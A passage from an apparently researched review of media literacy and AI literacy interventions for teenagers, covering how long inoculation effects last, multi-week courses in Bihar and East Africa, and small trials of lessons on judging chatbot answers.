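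In *A meta-analysis of media literacy interventions for deviant behaviors*, Xie, Gai and Zhou (2019) found that programs reduced "deviant behaviors" by 0.32 SD straight afterwards and by 0.23 SD at follow-up, across 23 studies. Their category combines alcohol, smoking and eating disorders with body dissatisfaction, which is a feeling, so the average can't show how much of the improvement was in what teenagers did.

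A trial with pupils aged 10 to 14 measured behavior more directly. Trained teachers taught a media literacy program to 804 pupils, while 1,039 others had their usual classes. According to the summary in *Treatment Modalities for Internet Addiction in Children and Adolescents*, gaming increased less among the pupils who took the program, and fewer of them became excessive gamers. The program had no effect on how many days or hours they spent on the internet. The pupils reported their own gaming, but if they had only been trying to please their teachers, they would probably have reported less internet use too.

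Other programs did not clearly change the intentions or attitudes that might lead to different behavior. High school students in *Effects of Media Literacy Intervention on Weight-Control Products Digital Marketing Targeting Adolescents* became better at analyzing advertisements for weight-control products and more confident that they could resist them. Their intention to buy the products fell slightly, but the drop could easily be due to chance. In *Promoting Media Literacy Online*, a program for students at sport high schools did not change how favorably they viewed performance-enhancing substances.

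In *Wellbeing-focused media literacy interventions in secondary schools*, Tibbs, Francis and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to review programs for 11- to 18-year-olds, including AI literacy programs. They want to find out which ones improve pupils' lives as well as their skills. They observe that designers often assume better skills will improve wellbeing, without explicitly evaluating wellbeing.

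### Why behavior lags behind knowledge

One explanation is that people don't think about accuracy when they share news. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) describes 2021 work by Gordon Pennycook and others, which found that people said they preferred accurate news but didn't share news accordingly. When the researchers drew their attention to accuracy, they shared better news. The Facebook and Twitter trials support this explanation, because a reminder that accuracy matters teaches people almost nothing, yet it changed what some of them shared. The changes were small, which suggests that inattention is only part of the problem, or that advertisements are a poor way to correct it.

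Habit probably matters too. Ceylan and others found that people share misinformation largely out of habit, and Roozenbeek and colleagues, who cite this research, expect short lessons to have little effect on habitual sharing. Habit could be a larger obstacle with chatbots, because many teenagers use them every day.

People also get something out of sharing. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a study by Osmundsen and others in which most people who shared misinformation seemed to have partisan motives, and very few shared it out of ignorance. This conflicts with the idea that they mostly aren't paying attention, and how much each cause contributes is still unsettled. If motives matter, a lesson should work better when it gives people a reason to use their skills. Democratic Erosion's evidence brief *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) reports some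 studies in which appeals to emotions, social norms or group loyalty made lessons work better. In *A Market-Based Approach to Combat Misinformation*, Nichols (2025) also found in three large studies that people shared better news when they could choose to take financial responsibility for its accuracy. Maya has no audience when she talks to a chatbot, but she gets reassurance, and checking whether it is justified would spoil it.

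The effort of checking a chatbot's answers probably discourages people from doing it, though the evidence is indirect. In the 2021 experiments on posting, researchers asked people to give structured reasons before sharing a headline. Sharing fell by 17% for false headlines and 18% for true ones, so the extra work put people off whether or not the news was accurate. The Charleston course teaches students to verify every fact, which is a lot of work late at night before a test.

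## How long the effect lasts, and whether it carries over to new subjects

A student who learns about chatbots in September might need the lesson in May. Most experiments on false news test people within minutes of teaching them, so they cannot show how much a student would retain months later. In studies with longer follow-up, the effects of videos, games and single sessions mostly fade within days or weeks, but the effects of some courses of about six hours have lasted for months, and in one case for a year.

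### How quickly short lessons fade

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 American adults to measure how long inoculation lasts. They tested a written message, the Bad News game and a short video about emotional manipulation. Some participants answered questions immediately afterwards, others about 10 or 30 days later. In the message and game experiments, people who had received the lesson took the final test only once, because answering the questions can itself refresh what they learned.

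The written message was about a petition that misleadingly suggests scientists disagree about the causes of global warming. Among people who saw the petition without any preparation, the estimated share of climate scientists who accept that humans are causing global warming fell from 84% to 80%. Among people who first read about the consensus and the false petition, it rose from 85% to 92%, closer to the true 97%.

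The table shows the gap, in standard deviations, between people who had a lesson and a control group. Some participants also received a booster eight or nine days after the lesson.

| Format | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
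| 30-second video, with a test straight afterwards | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The message kept 38% of its initial effect after 29 days (0.28 ÷ 0.74), and the game kept 31% after only nine days. Most of the loss came early, as in ordinary forgetting. The message lost 48% of its initial effect in the first eight days and another 14% over the next three weeks.

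The message's effect probably lasted longer than the game's because people had less to remember. The message dealt with one false claim about one subject, while Bad News teaches six techniques that apply to almost anything. The broader lesson would be more useful to Maya, since nobody can predict which wrong answer a chatbot will give her, but its effect also fades faster.

The video's effect seems to have lasted best, with 78% of it left after 29 days, but everyone in that experiment took a test right after watching. Without a booster or such a test, Maertens and colleagues report, the effects of videos and games lost statistical significance within two weeks. Two other experiments, with 1,176 people in all, examined the role of the test directly. Forty-eight hours after an inoculation video, people who had practiced on social media posts immediately after watching were still 0.42 SD better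 than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. People who had watched the same video without practicing afterward were no better than the control group (0.01 SD). The results for the game were similar.

The effect of a video on its own may disappear within two days, and some of the lasting effect in longer studies comes from the practice people got when researchers tested them. A teacher can easily provide similar practice with a five-minute exercise at the end of a lesson, but a company that shows the video as an advertisement usually can't.

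Other studies of brief lessons found similar results. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a review, describes an earlier study of Bad News in which the effect disappeared over two months unless people took regular tests. According to *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, a one-off media literacy lesson improved judgment by 0.20 SD in the United States and 0.13 SD in India, but the effects later shrank to 0.08 and 0.05 SD. The effect of one inoculation fell from 0.95 SD to 0.28 SD within a week.

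Very little of this evidence comes from teenagers. In one randomized trial, 1,476 adolescents acted as the family expert and wrote to less experienced relatives about six ways to spot misinformation. The immediate effect was 0.17 standard deviations, and it had disappeared after four weeks.

### Reminders of the content and reminders of the threat

In McGuire's theory, the warning in an inoculation motivates people to defend themselves. If a lesson fades because people lose that motivation, repeating the warning should restore it, whereas if they forget what they learned, repeating the content should.

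Maertens and colleagues tested the threat warning and the explanation of the technique separately in their last video experiment, which 2,220 people completed. Nine days after the first video, some participants watched it again. Others watched a threat booster, which had emotional music and a warning about manipulative content online but didn't explain how the manipulation works. Another group watched a memory booster, which explained the technique again without the music or warning.

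| Second video | Effect on spotting manipulation at 29 days | Gain in recall over no booster | Gain in motivation over no booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (an unrelated video) | 0.23 SD | – | – |
| Threat booster | 0.26 SD | None detectable | None detectable |
| Original video again | 0.25 SD | 0.33 SD | None detectable |
| Memory booster | 0.44 SD | 0.27 SD | None detectable |

The threat booster didn't make people more motivated or better informed. The researchers suggest that a threat alone is unlikely to help, since people who feel alarmed still need something to do about it. Across all five experiments, what people remembered of the lesson predicted their judgment better than how motivated they said they were. A school that wants its lessons to last should therefore use the reminder to explain, for example, how flattery works, rather than how dangerous chatbots are.

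Memory can't be the whole explanation. Watching the original video again improved recall at least as much as the memory booster did, but it hardly improved judgment. The game's booster, a five-minute new chapter, raised recall by 0.54 SD over a single play but had no reliable effect on judgment at 29 days. However, that experiment lost many participants and had only about 135 people in each group. Even for the written message, the difference between one dose and two (0.28 against 0.48 SD) could be due to chance. Boosters probably help, but the evidence is weaker than the vaccine metaphor suggests, and nobody in these experiments received more than one. Maertens and colleagues warn that psychological inoculation protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner.

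The participants also do not much resemble Maya. In the last experiment, their average age was 53, and 60% of those who started missed at least one of the three sessions.

### A four-month course in Bihar

The best evidence that the effects of teaching can last comes from *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025), which tested a course on health misinformation for pupils aged 13 to 18 in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. The researchers worked with a state government agency to offer the course, and the trial covered 583 villages and about 13,500 pupils. They assigned whole villages rather than individual pupils to the course or to a comparison group, which reduced the chance that pupils would pass the lessons on to classmates who weren't taking the course.

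Pupils in the course attended four 90-minute after-school sessions in community libraries over 14 weeks. They learned what misinformation is and what harm it does, then how bias affects readers and the news media, then how to check a source or claim. In the last session they practiced talking to relatives who spread false stories, with one pupil playing a parent and another the child. The teachers set homework, handed out summary sheets and went over earlier material each time.

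Pupils in the other villages took four classes in conversational English. This is a better comparison than no class, because both groups gave up the same time and could earn a government certificate. But the researchers recruited the English teachers separately, so part of the effect may come from better teachers rather than what they taught.

In the weeks after the last session, interviewers visited the pupils at home and asked them to judge eight health stories, four true and four false. Only two of the eight had come up in class. About four months after the course, interviewers telephoned a random subsample of 2,059 pupils and one parent or guardian of each.

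| Outcome (effect in SDs) | After the course | About four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true health stories from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Deciding which health stories to share | 0.21 | Not reported |
| Judging sources | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Preferring scientifically tested treatments | 0.21 | Not reported |
| Telling true political stories from false ones | Not tested | 0.31 |
| Parents: telling true health stories from false ones | Not tested | 0.27 |

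These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include pupils who missed sessions. On average, pupils attended about three of the four sessions, and 53% attended all of them. But every family in the trial had agreed to a government course before the researchers assigned the villages, so the results describe volunteers. A compulsory lesson would also reach pupils who would never have signed up.

The effect on parents was 0.27 SD, nearly as large as the effect on the pupils, even though nobody taught the parents anything. They may have read the summary sheets, helped with homework or listened to their children. If a teenager hides her chatbot use, it could matter that a parent knows what to ask.

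At first, the course made pupils slightly more suspicious of true stories. Amar and colleagues don't regard this as a problem in a place where pupils began by believing nearly everything, and the difference was no longer detectable after four months. Pupils were still more inclined to reject false stories, by 0.33 SD, so the lasting gain looks like better judgment and not just blanket doubt.

The course made pupils better at judging stories, but it did not clearly make them more active. The researchers gave pupils two choices with something at stake. They could enter a lottery for a subscription to either a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and they could volunteer as a "truth ambassador" to help the local government dispel rumors. Overall, the course changed neither choice. It did have a positive effect among boys, which Amar and colleagues explain by local norms that make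 it harder for girls to speak up or take a public role. That is plausible, and girls improved as much as boys in judging stories. But the gap between boys and girls was statistically clear only for what pupils said about checking and correcting information. For the two choices, a gap at least that large would arise by chance fairly often (p = 0.15).

### How much the Bihar pupils kept

For telling true health stories from false ones, retention after four months was:

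0.26 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.81, or about 80%

That is much higher than the 38% of its effect that the written message kept after one month, but the two figures aren't comparable. Maertens and colleagues first measured the effect within minutes. Interviewers in Bihar took five weeks to finish their first round, so some pupils had presumably forgotten part of the course by then. Nobody measured the effect on the last day of the course, but if it was 0.45 SD, true retention would be 58%.

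The first Bihar survey was also done face to face, and the second by telephone with a sixth as many pupils. Because the effects are in SDs, a change in the spread of scores would alter the ratio between them even if pupils had forgotten nothing. The later estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.35 SD, which would put retention between about 50% and 110%. Pupils kept a good part of what they learned, and 80% is a reasonable middle guess.

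Some skills faded more than others. The effect on judging sources fell by about half, though the follow-up used a shorter measure. At four months, pupils trusted unreliable sources less than the comparison group did, but they didn't trust reliable ones more. Chatbot users need to do both, because they also have to recognize when a textbook or doctor is right.

### One year later in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda

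Three randomized trials in East Africa followed pupils for longer. Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024) combined the results in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*. Ordinary teachers attended a two- or three-day workshop, then taught ten 40-minute lessons on judging health claims, including why a new treatment isn't necessarily better. The trials covered 244 schools and 11,344 pupils with an average age of nearly 16. Pupils took an 18-question multiple-choice test and passed if they answered at least nine questions correctly.

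Just after the lessons, 58.1% of pupils in the schools that taught them passed. A year later, 52.6% did. Chesire and colleagues subtract the pass rate that guessing alone would produce (10.8%) and report that pupils retained 88% of what they had learned:

(52.6 − 10.8) ÷ (58.1 − 10.8) ≈ 0.88

But pupils in the comparison schools improved a little during the year, from 25.7% to 28.7%. After adjusting for differences between schools, the advantage of having had the lessons shrank from 33.3 to 25.6 percentage points, so 77% of it remained. This is the more useful figure for a school deciding whether to offer a course. On the stricter standard of 14 correct answers, the advantage fell from 18.1 to 12.4 points, or 69% of the original.

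The lessons lost only about a quarter of their effect in a year, which is very good for a school course. Just over a quarter of the pupils did not take the second test, though Chesire and colleagues found little sign that this distorted the outcome. But 42% of the pupils failed a test on the material straight after the ten lessons, and 47% failed a year later.

In the trials, about half the teachers (49.5%) said they had sometimes or often seen pupils relying on the unreliable claims that the lessons had used as examples. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to know how many of those pupils already believed the claims. Still, this possible side effect should concern designers of inoculation lessons, because weakened examples are central to inoculation and some pupils may remember the example but forget the refutation.

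### Near and far transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which people use a skill on something much like what they practiced, from far transfer, in which the subject, setting or form of the problem is quite different, though the difference is one of degree.

For the Bihar pupils, who had discussed health stories in class, judging a new health story was near transfer. Judging political stories was farther transfer, because the course deliberately avoided politics and the stories had spread during India's 2024 general election, after classes had finished. The course improved pupils' judgement of political stories about as much as their judgement of health stories (0.31 against 0.26 SD, a difference well within the margin of error), and the researchers found no consistent difference between pupils from families with different party loyalties. This is impressive, because people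 often defend false stories that suit their party. But only the subject had changed, as an interviewer still presented a claim and asked the pupil whether it was accurate.

Chesire and colleagues also changed the setting. A year after the lessons, ten randomly chosen pupils in each school described a health claim they had come across in the past week. Among those who identified the claim and its basis correctly, 61.6% of pupils who had taken the lessons judged its reliability correctly, compared with 41.8% of pupils who had not. This comes closer to what Maya would have to do, because the pupils were judging claims from their own lives that nobody had selected for them. However, they were no longer a random group, because the researchers had excluded everyone who answered an earlier question incorrectly.

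In the same exercise, pupils also said whether they would follow the claim and why. The lessons made no substantial difference to these answers. Most pupils in both groups relied on personal experience (84% of those who had taken the lessons and 90% of the others). The pupils who were taught had learned to judge a claim's reliability, but they gave that judgment little more weight in their decisions.

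Even direct teaching sometimes fails when the form of the problem changes. Marten and Stadtler (2025), in *Building resilience against online misinformation*, tested a course for 366 pupils in grades 7 and 8, which also lasted four 90-minute lessons. It taught pupils to check who is behind a claim and to compare it with other sources. They became better at both than classmates who had learned about misinformation in general, and the gains remained at a later follow-up. But the course also included exercises on checking videos that might be deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI), and the pupils did no better on those. They also still trusted looking for visible flaws, which the course had tried to discourage.

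A conversation with a chatbot is near the far end of the scale. Maya is reading a friendly reply to her own question, possibly about herself, rather than rating a separate claim. The political result in Bihar gives some reason to hope that general habits of checking can carry over to new subjects, but it cannot show that they hold when all these things change at once.

### Single sessions that found nothing

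Several face-to-face programs in India and elsewhere produced no measurable benefit. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan described an experiment with 1,224 people during the 2019 Indian elections. Some received an hour of in-person training on inoculation, corrections and the importance of checking information. On average, the training had no measurable effect, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying false stories that suited their side.

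Amar and colleagues, including Badrinathan, list other failures of this kind. Tips that improved judgment among English-speaking Indians online had no effect when trainers delivered them face to face, and an inoculation lesson adapted for people offline also had no effect.

Lessons have had disappointing results in schools with good internet access too. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, followed 459 pupils at a Swedish school. Some classes played Bad News for about half an hour and discussed it with their teacher. Others spent the same time on a fact-checking workshop that taught lateral reading. Three months later, neither group judged news any better than the classes that had done neither. The fact-checking group was also no more likely to use a search engine or a reverse image search during the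 test. About 13% of them did, roughly the same as before the workshop.

Nygren and Efimova did not test pupils immediately after the lessons, so it is unclear whether the effect faded or the lessons never worked in that school. Fading is more likely, because previous classroom studies of both methods found gains after a few days. The study was also small, with only 79 pupils in the comparison group. The researchers couldn't fully control how the school assigned classes, and they measured each outcome with only a few items. They could have missed a modest lasting benefit, but probably not one as large as the 0.65 SD that earlier research found for the workshop.

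| Program | Teaching time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chesire and colleagues, East Africa | 6 hours 40 minutes over a school term | About 77% of the advantage left after one year |
| Amar and colleagues, Bihar | 6 hours over 14 weeks | About 80% of the effect left after four months |
| Marten and Stadtler, grades 7 and 8 | 6 hours | Checking skills held at follow-up, with no gain on deepfakes |
| Badrinathan, India | 1 hour | No average effect |
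| Nygren and Efimova, Sweden | One lesson | No effect after three months |

### What the longer courses did differently

The obvious difference is teaching time. Pupils in Bihar who came to only one session seemed to gain nothing, and for most outcomes an effect appeared only among those who came to at least three. Amar and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because keen pupils attend more often. More time also doesn't guarantee a larger effect. Maertens and colleagues found that a 30-second video could work as well as a version of nearly two minutes.

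The spacing of lessons may matter more than the total hours. The Bihar sessions were two or three weeks apart and each began by reviewing the last, so pupils in effect received three boosters as well as homework. This fits what Maertens and colleagues found about reminders of content, except that the Bihar pupils could use the skill without remembering the theory, which is puzzling. When interviewers asked them to define ideas from the course, such as confirmation bias, they did no better than pupils who had studied English. Perhaps months of practice had given them a habit, whereas someone who has watched one video has only the memory of it to rely on. No trial has yet compared six hours in a single week with six hours spread over a term, so the benefit of spacing is still an inference.

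Badrinathan told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the government's backing deserved the most credit, because it made parents want to send their children and made pupils take the classes seriously. The Bihar program also had 50 teachers chosen from 400 applicants, among them journalists and fact-checkers. In East Africa, however, ordinary schoolteachers got lasting results after a short workshop. The Swedish lessons also came from ordinary teachers in an official school, but they failed. Official authority may help attendance, but it isn't enough to make a single lesson work.

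The Bihar course also suited local life. Its examples came from Indian WhatsApp groups, and it taught pupils how to disagree politely with an elder, which matters where pupils hear false stories from their families. This probably helped, but some of the single sessions that failed in India were also adapted for people without internet access. Of the four explanations, repeated practice over several weeks has the most support and would be the easiest for American schools to copy. Amar and colleagues put the cost in India at $4.84 per pupil, or less than a dollar if existing teachers taught the course.

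### From Bihar to a teenager with a chatbot

Only 11.5% of the Bihar pupils owned a phone, and 19% used the internet, while many American teenagers use chatbots every day. Whether a similar course would protect American teenagers depends on why the Bihar course worked.

The Bihar pupils trusted nearly everything at first. In the comparison group, 55% believed that exorcism can treat snake bites. A course has plenty of room to improve such judgment, but less with pupils who have heard for years that they shouldn't believe everything online. However, American teenagers' answers to Common Sense Media showed that they also have a lot to learn about chatbots.

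Such classes were also rare and welcome. More than 95% of the parents interviewed, in both groups, said they would enroll their children again. Amar and colleagues warn against assuming that the course would work in other poor regions without the same support, but they see no reason why it should fail in richer countries where schools are engaging and people trust institutions. The Swedish result weakens the case for that optimism a little, although a single lesson isn't a fair test of a six-hour course. Badrinathan's next study, in Brazilian public schools, will compare two ways of teaching media literacy, which should help show what matters in the method.

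The effects in Bihar did not differ consistently between households with and without mobile internet. That is mildly reassuring, but a phone shared by a whole family is very different from a chatbot that a teenager uses in private.

Daily use could push retention in either direction. A pupil who talks to a chatbot every day can practice every day, and practice seems to help people retain a lesson. But in the experiments that most convincingly improved judgment, participants were told whether they had been right, and chatbots rarely provide that feedback. If Maya checks nine chemistry answers against her textbook and all nine are correct, she will come to think checking is a waste of time, and she may well not check the tenth. The Bihar pupils had no such daily experience working against the course, so their 80% may be too high for her.

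## Lessons about AI, tested on pupils

The courses that lasted in Bihar and East Africa taught pupils to judge news and health claims, and pupils in those trials did not use chatbots. In *The lesson of AI literacy class*, Singer reported for The New York Times that lessons about chatbots are becoming more common, and described a new class for high school seniors in Newark, New Jersey. Evidence that these lessons work is limited. In the two most direct tests, researchers compared how pupils who had taken a lesson and pupils who had not used a chatbot's answers. One test had 36 pupils and the other 116, and neither ran for more than two days after the lesson.

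### A four-minute text for Estonian pupils

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) studied pupils aged 18 and 19 in their last year of Estonian high school. The researchers randomly assigned each pupil one of two texts. Nineteen read an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, what mistakes it makes (with screenshots of real ones) and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only the opening of that text, a general introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. On average, pupils took 4.3 minutes to read the full text and 0.9 minutes to read the introduction.

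Everyone then worked on eight math puzzles from a contest for grades 7 and 8. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's actual answer, which was right for four of the eight. Pupils decided whether to use the answer, and those who declined it chose from four other options.

Some of the mistakes were obvious from ChatGPT's working. In one puzzle, it calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted its conclusion.

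| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Declined a right answer (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The seven-point difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance. Judging by the spread of results in each group, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. The increase in under-reliance is harder to attribute to chance (0.78 SD, p = 0.025), although it is based on 28 declined answers out of 76 in one group and 13 out of 68 in the other.

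Overall, pupils who read the full text of the lesson were worse at telling good answers from bad. They accepted 63% of right answers and 49% of wrong ones, a gap of 14 points, while the comparison group accepted 81% and 56%, a gap of 25 points.

The obvious explanation is that reading about errors made pupils distrust ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru think this fits poorly, because general distrust should also have reduced over-reliance. But with so few pupils, an 18-point fall in over-reliance would be within the margin of error, so their objection isn't decisive. The lesson didn't slow pupils down either, as both groups took about a minute and a half per decision. Pupils who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so taking longer was linked to more doubt but not clearly to better judgment.

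The study's weaknesses could skew its results in different directions. The comparison text described only ChatGPT's strengths, which may have made those 17 pupils more trusting than pupils who had read nothing. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who skimmed the lesson in under 30 seconds. A school has to count such pupils, but the lesson failed even without them. The pupils were volunteers from 10 of the 72 schools invited, could not ask ChatGPT anything, and were four years older than Maya.

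Adults have done better in similar experiments. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error among university students. But they point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as ChatGPT.

### The same habits with a more accurate chatbot

Half of the answers in the Estonian experiment were wrong, which is far worse than a pupil should expect with ordinary homework. How much harm a lesson like this does depends on how often the chatbot is right:

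wrong decisions = (share of wrong answers × over-reliance) + (share of right answers × under-reliance)

Suppose a pupil gets 100 answers, 50 of them wrong. Without the lesson, she accepts 55.9% of the wrong ones (27.9 answers) and rejects 19.1% of the right ones (9.6), so she makes about 37.5 bad decisions. With the lesson, she accepts fewer wrong answers (24.3) but rejects more right ones (18.4), so she makes about 42.8 bad decisions.

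| Chatbot's accuracy | Bad decisions per 100 answers, no lesson | Bad decisions per 100 answers, with lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5 | 42.8 |
| 90% | 22.8 | 38.0 |

When a chatbot is right 90% of the time, pupils have few wrong answers to catch, and almost all the harm comes from rejecting correct ones. At these rates, the lesson would do more good than harm only with a chatbot that was right less than about 29% of the time. The lesson suits a less accurate chatbot than the one pupils have, and the mismatch grows as chatbots improve.

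The calculation assumes that pupils would accept and decline at the same rates however accurate the chatbot was, which is probably wrong because people who see a tool succeed come to trust it. The calculation also relies on a sample of only 36 people, so the direction of the result is more informative than the exact figures.

It also treats both mistakes as equally bad. At 90% accuracy, the lesson prevents 0.7 wrong acceptances per 100 answers but adds 16 needless rejections. A wrong acceptance would have to be about 22 times as bad as a needless rejection for the lesson to be worthwhile. That seems unlikely for a chemistry answer but quite plausible for advice about a dose of medicine.

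Needless rejections also do less harm outside the laboratory, especially when pupils know how to check an answer. In the experiment, a pupil who declined ChatGPT's answer could no longer choose it, so declining a right answer guaranteed a wrong one. Maya can doubt an answer, look in her textbook and find within a few minutes that the chatbot was right.

### A two-hour workshop in a French school

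*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on that next step for pupils aged 13 to 15. In two hours, pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. They then worked in small groups, where they looked at a prompt (the message a user types), predicted whether it would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

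Two days later they had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, mostly a small version of GPT-4o. Another group did the same without the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out some of the information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this. An invented example of a weak prompt is "Why do some things float?" for an exercise about a particular object in salt water. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own, then ask follow-up questions. They finished with an answer in their own words.

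| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The follow-up rates cover only tasks in which a pupil had accepted a weak prompt, so they have to be multiplied by the rates in the first row. Trained pupils left about 21% of weak prompts uncorrected throughout (51.5% × 40.8%), compared with about 48% for the other pupils (66.7% × 72.1%). These results are approximate because Clerc and colleagues averaged the follow-up rates by pupil, but the difference is large.

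Acceptance of good prompts fell by much less, and that small drop could be chance. This looks better than the Estonian result, though the workshop didn't clearly make pupils better at telling good prompts from weak ones. Trained pupils scored higher on a signal detection measure of that ability, but the difference could also be chance (p = 0.15). Replacing a good prompt with their own led to worse final answers among untrained pupils but not among trained ones. Trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's reply was correct.

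The benefit to the finished work was modest, at about 0.3 SD, and both groups scored little more than half marks even though they could use a chatbot. The work didn't count towards a grade, which may have lowered both groups' scores.

The larger problem is that the two groups may have differed from the start. The school's timetable decided which classes took the workshop, so the trained classes may already have been better at science, and Clerc and colleagues had no measure of that. Of the 162 pupils who took part, 27 had attended the workshop but were absent for the test, and the researchers excluded another 19 who did not finish all six exercises. To be counted, trained pupils had to attend on both days, but untrained pupils only once. If the absentees were less diligent, the results overstate the workshop's effect. This is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one in follow-up questions,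 but it could easily explain a difference of one point out of 20.

The workshop also covered only part of AI literacy. Clerc and colleagues say that it left out flattery by chatbots, checking facts against outside sources and deciding when not to use AI. After the two-hour workshop, Maya would probably write a better question about moles and press the chatbot when its explanation was vague, but she would not have practised checking its answer against the textbook.

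Teachers who want to cover outside checking can use Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, a one-hour lesson on a Stanford University website that applies lateral reading to AI answers. Lateral reading has better evidence behind it than most methods of judging news, but Mah gives no test results for the chatbot version. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes a three-day course in Greek schools in which the researcher showed pupils questions that ChatGPT-5 had answered with invented facts, and the pupils then asked it the same questions themselves. They also used it to write quizzes and explain hard concepts, which comes close to Puppart and Aru's advice that lessons should cover both what chatbots do well and where they go wrong. The errors were known in advance, so the course does not show whether pupils became better at judging unfamiliar answers.

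### Deciding not to ask

A person can also avoid a bad answer by taking the question elsewhere. The evidence on teaching this comes from adults. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analyzed answers from 592 Australians who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw the material as still images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions.

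For higher-risk questions, the average was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For lower-risk questions, the material made no difference. A teacher would want this pattern, because people became more careful only where care mattered. The Estonian text produced no such pattern, perhaps because it described ChatGPT's faults in general, while the Australian material dealt with a particular kind of decision.

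But these are only intentions that adults reported in a survey. Teenagers who decide against asking a chatbot may also not ask someone better, since most of the young people in RAND's survey who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. A lesson that persuades such pupils not to ask a chatbot needs to show them where else to get help.

### Feeling competent and being competent

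In Estonia, pupils who read the full text felt better informed than the comparison group about how ChatGPT works (0.70 SD) and how to use it (0.76 SD), but they then accepted almost half of the wrong answers. Schools usually judge a lesson by asking pupils what they thought of it, which would have given an encouraging result here.

In *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested an online module on writing prompts in six secondary school classrooms in East Asia. Pupils wrote a prompt for each of three scenarios, such as preparing for a quiz the next day. They saw the chatbot's reply and got immediate feedback on the prompt from an automatic grader. Afterwards, their agreement with the statement "I know how to use AI to help me learn" was 10.4% higher, but their average score on a six-question test was 4.4 both before and after the module.

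Pupils did so well on the test at the start that they had little room to improve, which partly explains the result. Their prompts had much more room to improve, since only 4% in the first exercise gave the chatbot any background about the pupil's situation. That share rose to 11% by the third exercise, but none of the other three skills compared across the exercises improved. In the third exercise, where a pupil was stuck on an assignment due the next day, about a third of prompts still asked outright for the solution. The study had no comparison group, so even the gain from 4% to 11% might reflect practice with the website. Xiao and colleagues suggest that pupils needed more exposure.

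The pupils could recognize a good prompt in a multiple-choice question but rarely wrote one. A quiz is more informative than a satisfaction survey, but it can still overstate what pupils will do in practice.

Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores. Across 2,765 German-speaking adults, the pooled correlation was 0.055, where 0 means the ratings don't help predict the scores and 1 means they predict them perfectly. The confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.16, so the true correlation may well be zero. Verí treats the estimate as exploratory because all three studies came from one research program and used versions of one questionnaire, and the largest study's reported correlation and p-value don't match.

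Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result among teachers. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, they gave 288 practicing and trainee teachers in Taiwan a questionnaire and a test built on the same framework. Correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even the highest would explain only about 6% of the differences in scores (0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.06).

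Zhang and colleagues also grouped the teachers by similar patterns of answers. Among the 186 who had already studied AI literacy, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. No such group appeared among the teachers without training, some of whom scored badly and rated themselves low. A little training may raise confidence faster than skill, but the study can't show this because the teachers weren't randomly assigned to training. If it does, that would matter for schools that send teachers on a short course and then ask them to teach the subject.

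Pupils seem no better at judging their own knowledge of AI. In the French study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about generative AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well they did on the science problems, although nobody had formally validated the questionnaire for that age group. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 153 Chinese middle school pupils, interviewed some of them, and concluded that pupils tended to overestimate their AI literacy. Both findings fit the Common Sense Media survey, in which most young people who claimed to know a lot about AI got a basic question about it wrong.

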